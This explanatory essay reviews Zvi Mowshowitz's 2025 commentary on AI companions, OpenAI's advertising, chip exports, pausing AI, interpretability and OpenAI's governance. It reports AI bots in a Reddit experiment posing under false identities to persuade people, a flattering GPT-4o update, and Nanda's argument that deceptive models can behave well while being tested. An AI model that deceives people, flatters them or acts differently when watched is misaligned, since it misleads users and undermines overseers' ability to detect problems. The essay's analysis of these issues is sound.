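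*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. That fits Mowshowitz's fears, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The randomly assigned personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

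If companions help in small amounts but do harm with heavy use, a company that earns more from heavy use has the wrong incentive. Neither study tested a companion designed to sell things or hold attention, which is the kind Mowshowitz expected from Meta.

Some of the alarm was probably excessive. Mowshowitz's later post *AI Companion Piece* reported that people mostly don't use companions for romance or erotica. In *A reluctant (and partial) defence of Mark Zuckerberg’s claims about AI friends*, Carrigan saw early signs that personal uses of chatbots in general were becoming the most common kind.

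In July 2026, Zuckerberg again rejected the idea that AI will make people less connected, as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported. In a 6,500-word essay that August, he argued that the biggest risk from AI is that one government or company will have too much power over it, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

### The "Evil Applications Division"

Mowshowitz had previously thought more highly of OpenAI. In #115, he wrote that the best thing about most AI products so far was that the big companies had avoided advertising, endless feeds and designs meant to hold people's attention. He called OpenAI's applications department the Evil Applications Division after the company announced that week that Fidji Simo, a board member and the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, would become its chief executive of applications.

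Simo was known for helping to build Facebook's advertising and video products. A former colleague, quoted in Mobile Dev Memo's *Obviously, OpenAI will monetize with ads*, gave her the most credit for putting ads in the News Feed on phones, and said those ads had saved the company. Mowshowitz reasoned that if OpenAI considered her the ideal person to run its products, it must want products like Facebook's. OpenAI was also thinking about a social network, and it had just released the flattering GPT-4o update because users in a trial liked it. He feared that it would test different chatbot personalities on its users and keep the most popular. He also wondered whether it would later spin off her division to escape the nonprofit's control.

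Mowshowitz asked, "Am I being unfair?" and said he wasn't sure. He didn't know Simo, hoped he was wrong and thought a separate applications division made sense. He had little evidence about her. She hadn't yet started the job when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so that episode is better evidence about the company's procedures than about her. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in Spyglass' *Cue Sunk My Battleship*, thought she seemed "a great hire" because she had experience with products on Facebook's scale and with a public company.

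Thompson believed that OpenAI needed the advertising business Mowshowitz feared. In March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he told Altman that OpenAI would need ads to serve billions of people. He argued that most people won't pay for software even if it makes them more productive, and that ads would let them use ChatGPT for free while OpenAI earned more from each of them. He also argued that even crude ads would reach the right people, because users tell ChatGPT what they want. Altman replied that he didn't like ads much and preferred subscriptions, or perhaps a 2% fee on purchases, with no way for sellers to pay for a better position.

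Thompson explains why ads would make money and might give more people access to good models, but that doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's fear about what a company will do to its product once it depends on ads.

OpenAI took Thompson's route. In September, Heath reported in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (2025) that Simo was meeting candidates, including former Facebook colleagues, to bring ads to ChatGPT. In January 2026, the company announced ads for its free and cheaper tiers. Analytics India Magazine pointed to financial pressure, since only 5% of users subscribed to the premium versions and OpenAI had burned through $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. In October 2024, Altman had called advertising "a last resort", according to Axios' *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* (2026). OpenAI promised that ads would never influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if it keeps that promise,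 it now has a reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones leave room for more ads.

OpenAI's record on companionship is less consistent. Before she started there, Simo wrote an essay about how AI could help people who don't feel comfortable opening up to family or friends. TechRadar's *Many people don't feel comfortable opening up to family or friends* said this had serious implications. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Zuckerberg could cite the protest as proof that people know what they value, and Mowshowitz could cite it as proof that they had grown attached to a model that flattered them.

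Also in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company added parental controls the next month. In October, Altman said ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but OpenAI later postponed the feature.

### The Reddit experiment

A chatbot that knows its users well might also be able to change their minds. In #114, Mowshowitz discussed an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI bots on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue. Members award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The bots earned one 18% of the time, against a human baseline of 3%, and ranked in the 98th percentile among the forum's experts. Before a bot replied, another AI could read the target's old posts and infer what might appeal to them.

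The comparison probably overstates how persuasive AI would be elsewhere. People come to the forum prepared to change their minds, and a delta records a concession that may not last. The bots also lied about themselves, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a hardworking city employee.

The forum's members were angry that the researchers had experimented on them without permission and broken its rules against bots. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought people were too hostile to such research. He would rather have scientists manipulate him in random directions than have someone do it to sell him a product or change his politics, though he also liked the idea of letting users opt in. Mowshowitz mostly agreed. He thought bots posing as people generally ruin a shared space, but the public benefit made a strong case for this experiment. He was less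 happy about the false identities. Letting users opt in would have solved the consent problem, but people who expect bots may be harder to persuade. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

Mowshowitz also complained that people used the phrase "superhuman persuasion" for four different abilities:

1. persuading people better than an average human does
2. persuading them better than experts, or than the best persuaders who ever lived
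3. persuading almost anyone of anything
4. getting anyone to do anything, in a single attempt

He added that circumstances matter as much as ability. A stranger who is resisting and can stop reading is the hardest target. Persuasion is easier if the AI knows who the person is, and easier still if it can recruit helpers and set up fake websites. He thought AI had clearly reached the first level and perhaps the second, because no human could research so many people so thoroughly. He considered the third a long way off, but had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible. OpenAI had recently dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and he wanted it put back.

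A later study, which Mowshowitz covered, casts doubt on how much the personal research matters. When Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured what makes AI more persuasive, personalization added less than one percentage point, while extra training added 3.5. Most of the gains came from packing more information into each message, and the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

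## What did he want governments and AI companies to do, and who disagreed?

Mowshowitz wanted the American government to keep China from getting advanced chips and to develop the ability to pause AI, but not to pause it yet. He wanted AI companies to find ways of controlling their models before making them much more powerful, and he wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep real control of the company. His main opponents on chips were David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Several of the people he argued with about pausing AI and understanding AI models shared his fears.

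### Chip exports

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office, to stop China from getting advanced chips through other countries or renting them there over the internet. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes three tiers: 18 close allies could buy freely, countries such as China and Russia could buy nothing, and most others faced limits. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a company from the middle tier could buy at most the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Approved American companies had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

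On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported the department's argument that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations. That week, President Trump announced large AI deals during a visit to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) would get a data center campus with five gigawatts of power. American companies would receive about 80% of the chips going to the country, and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 would receive the rest. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips.

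Sacks had written, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*). He believed that America would win if the world used American technology, and that Huawei would take any market America left open. He pointed out that Huawei had already sold telecom equipment to the Gulf states, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls "a failure" that month and said they had helped cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%.

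Mowshowitz replied in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (2025) that the race depends on who can use the chips rather than who sells them, because whoever has the most computing power is most likely to reach superintelligence first. He argued that America and China were making as many AI chips as they could, so every chip sent to the Gulf was one fewer in America, and Huawei had few to sell the Gulf instead. The figures for 2025 support him. Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, while a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, mostly for China.

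Sacks had a better case about later years, when Huawei might have chips to spare. Mowshowitz answered that early sales don't lock customers in, because any chip can run any model and switching models is easy. His argument holds better for models than for chips, because programmers write much of their AI code for Nvidia's own software, CUDA, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes work.

Sacks and Mowshowitz also disagreed about security. Sacks thought smuggling was easy to prevent because an inspector could visit a data center and count the server racks. Mowshowitz objected that someone could swap the chips for dummies, and that a Chinese company could use the real ones remotely. He asked o3 how many chips a G42 data center would lose under such inspections, and it estimated 5% to 50%, or 1% to 10% of all the chips in the UAE. This estimate is weak evidence because it is a model's guess, and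 Mowshowitz presumed that the real precautions would be better. He worried more about remote access than about smuggling.

He accepted that the deal could be good if Americans controlled the data centers physically and digitally. He also praised a guide written for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on how to judge the deals by the number of chips, who would benefit, the security measures and what America got in return. The research firm SemiAnalysis defended the deal because the Gulf had money and electricity and would be tied to American technology. Mowshowitz thought America could produce the electricity itself if it wanted to. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that five gigawatts is only about 1% of average American electricity output, although a national average doesn't show how quickly any one site could get that much power.

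### The 3,000 chips in Malaysia

When Malaysia announced its Huawei project later in May, Sacks wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration had withdrawn the diffusion rule just in time. Mowshowitz answered that chips equivalent to those in the project would cost about $14 million. Malaysia had spent more than $1 billion on American and Taiwanese chips in each of the previous two months, so this was about 1% of a month's purchases.

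His figure of $14 million is too low. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C could do about 780 trillion calculations a second, against 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Matching 3,000 910Cs would therefore take about 2,370 H100s, which would cost $59 million to $71 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would be cheaper. Each rack holds 72 processors that do about 2,500 trillion calculations a second, so 13 racks would be enough, costing $39 million at roughly $3 million each.

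Replacing the Huawei chips would thus have cost three to five times what he said, or 4% to 7% of what Malaysia was spending in a month. His conclusion still holds, because American and Taiwanese suppliers would have had about 97% of the market over those two months even with the whole Huawei project counted. The project was also too small to show that Huawei could compete abroad. But Sacks's stronger argument was about what Huawei might sell later, which can't be judged from the size of this project.

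Mowshowitz was more worried about the billion dollars, which would buy more than 30,000 H100s a month. He suspected that many of Malaysia's chips were ending up in China. Malaysia was also building a lot of data centers, so the purchases alone don't prove it.

### What happened to the chips

In May 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. Better evidence of smuggling soon emerged. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That same month, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In December, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

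The administration also decided to let Nvidia sell more to China directly. In July 2025 it allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Sacks said the sales would stop Huawei from gaining a bigger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). In December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% cut of the revenue, and the Commerce Department issued rules for those sales in January 2026.

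The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying H20s, and in December 2025 Sacks said China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent. That weakens his argument, since China was evidently going to support Huawei whether or not Nvidia could sell there. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that the Commerce Department did not authorize exports of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain until November 2025, and that it attached strict security and reporting conditions. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) argued that writing such standards into policy would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

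But in July 2026, the department moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. G42 could now buy chips without those conditions, and the limits on Chinese remote access lapsed with the licenses that had imposed them. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return. Iranian missiles and drones had also hit data centers in the region, a danger separate from the ones Mowshowitz had raised. The government gave up the protections that he had said would decide whether the deal was worth making, though the new rule isn't evidence that China has used the chips.

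### Could the government pause AI?

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. He also worried about the end of cybersecurity and about teenagers who talk to chatbots designed to hook them. He hoped Pope Leo would provide the moral leadership on AI that he thought the American government couldn't.

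Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised. He read Vance's answer about pausing as an "opening bid", meaning that Vance might agree to a pause if it was necessary and China paused too. That reading was generous, because Vance had only said that he didn't know. Mowshowitz was less impressed by Vance's talk of removing barriers to energy production, which he said meant little until something changed. He wrote that if politicians could propose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, they could propose one on state laws that restrict the supply of electricity.

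In #115, Mowshowitz argued that governments should put a lot of effort into creating the ability to pause, which he called "very different from advocating for actually halting" now. He thought an off switch would be hard to build, and harder the longer they waited. Narayanan, in his conversation with Cotra, wanted definitive evidence of specific problems before anyone restricted AI. Mowshowitz replied that such evidence would come at least a year or two too late. His own proposal has a similar problem, since a government with an off switch would still have to decide when to use it, and he didn't say what should persuade it to.

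Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to sign an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. They argued in their book that if anyone built it with anything like current methods, everyone would die. That May, Mowshowitz thought this was rather likely but was less certain than they were. When a critic asked whether Yudkowsky really put the probability at 100%, Mowshowitz defended the book's title, agreeing that titles almost never include probabilities.

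Some of their critics thought that institutions would protect people. One argued on X that superintelligent AIs would inherit a civilization whose legal and economic systems also protected weaker beings, and that tearing those systems down wouldn't be worthwhile. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting gods to spare squirrels because earlier, weaker beings had built things that happened to protect squirrels. The science fiction writer David Brin proposed having AIs hold one another accountable, with incentives to cooperate. Mowshowitz doubted that people would actually set up such a system, or that it would last. He added that successful traders have no particular reason to keep trading with someone who can't compete. These replies show that trade and institutions don't guarantee people's survival, but they don't show that those protections would fail.

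Mowshowitz seems to have differed from Yudkowsky and Soares more over what was achievable than over the risk of extinction. In his September 2025 review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he added "probably" to the title's claim. That can't explain why he had stopped short of calling for a halt, since even a much lower chance of extinction would justify one if it could work. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he discussed the need to pace development of the most advanced AI and whether modest prudence would be enough.

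### Would anyone understand the models in time?

One reason to slow down would be to learn how AI models work. Amodei explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers grow models more than they build them and can't say precisely why a model gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by looking inside the model. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million "features" in one model, each a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. It had also traced some of the connections between features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin.

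Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He strongly expected one within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he called for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls. He thought well-enforced controls could give America a lead of one or two years, part of which it could spend on interpretability.

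Mowshowitz objected that, on those dates, the scan would come three to eight years too late. Amodei had raised the same worry, but his remedies don't obviously solve it, because a lead of one or two years can't cover a gap of at least three. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Amodei hadn't said whether the 5 to 10 years assumed help from the AI geniuses, who might finish the research much faster. He criticized Amodei for sympathizing with people unconvinced by "vague theoretical arguments" that AI might learn to deceive or seek power, because he thought the case was already much stronger than that.

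Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that the scan would ever be reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that current tools make errors and that models pack many concepts into the same neurons, so it is hard to be confident that nothing is hidden. Tests of a model's behavior also have serious flaws, because a deceptive model can behave well when it knows someone is testing it. He recommended combining several imperfect methods, including having another AI read a model's written reasoning.

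Mowshowitz agreed that interpretability wasn't enough, but he doubted that several weak defenses would stop a highly intelligent AI, which might suddenly defeat them all. Nanda was also pessimistic about superintelligence and mainly hoped that his portfolio would help with earlier systems. Mowshowitz also agreed with Nanda's claim that Amodei had implied interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. Nanda later corrected the claim, noting that Amodei hadn't explicitly said so. Amodei had written that developers would use interpretability scans along with other methods.

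Since then, the hope of understanding models completely has faded. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by December his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was working on methods it could test on current ones. Anthropic has about a year left to meet its more modest goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Amodei's forecast for powerful AI also runs to the end of 2027, and models have come much closer to his description since he made it. So Mowshowitz's worry about the order of events still looks justified.

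### Who would control OpenAI?

If a company found a serious problem in a model, someone would need the authority to stop its release. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board had that authority over the commercial business. In December 2024, the company proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control. In April 2025, former employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. On 5 May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

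Mowshowitz suspected that the nonprofit would keep very little. The journalist Garrison Lovely then obtained a 13-page letter from OpenAI's lawyers to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. It confirmed that the nonprofit could fire the new corporation's directors. Mowshowitz replied in #117 that "the power to fire the people who decide X" is very different from deciding X. If directors released a dangerous model, the nonprofit could fire them afterward, but that might be too late.

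OpenAI's existing agreement put its mission ahead of profit, while the new company's directors would have to balance the two. Lovely reported that legal scholars couldn't find a case in which a court had enforced a Delaware corporation's public benefit. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with the *Not For Private Gain* coalition, said OpenAI could solve this by stating in the new company's founding documents that the mission comes first.

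In a letter, OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit board was stronger than ever and that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure. They also denied that OpenAI had ever planned to end nonprofit control. Mowshowitz said other parts of the letter contradicted this denial. SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed".

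OpenAI's history shows how weak formal control can be. The nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, when it still had full authority over the business, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Mowshowitz was right that the power to fire directors is weaker than the power to make decisions, but the board had the power to make decisions in 2023 and still couldn't make this one last.

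OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating terms with both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Mowshowitz thought this was far too little for what the nonprofit had given up, and in the title of his post he called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history.

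Under the final terms, he was right about most business decisions. The company's directors make them, and the foundation relies on its power to replace those directors. On safety and security, the attorneys general got more than OpenAI had offered in May. The directors must consider only the mission when deciding those questions, and a committee of the foundation can itself stop the release of a model. This supports Whitmer's and Mowshowitz's view that pressure on the attorneys general could improve the deal. At first, though, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was less independent than its powers suggest.
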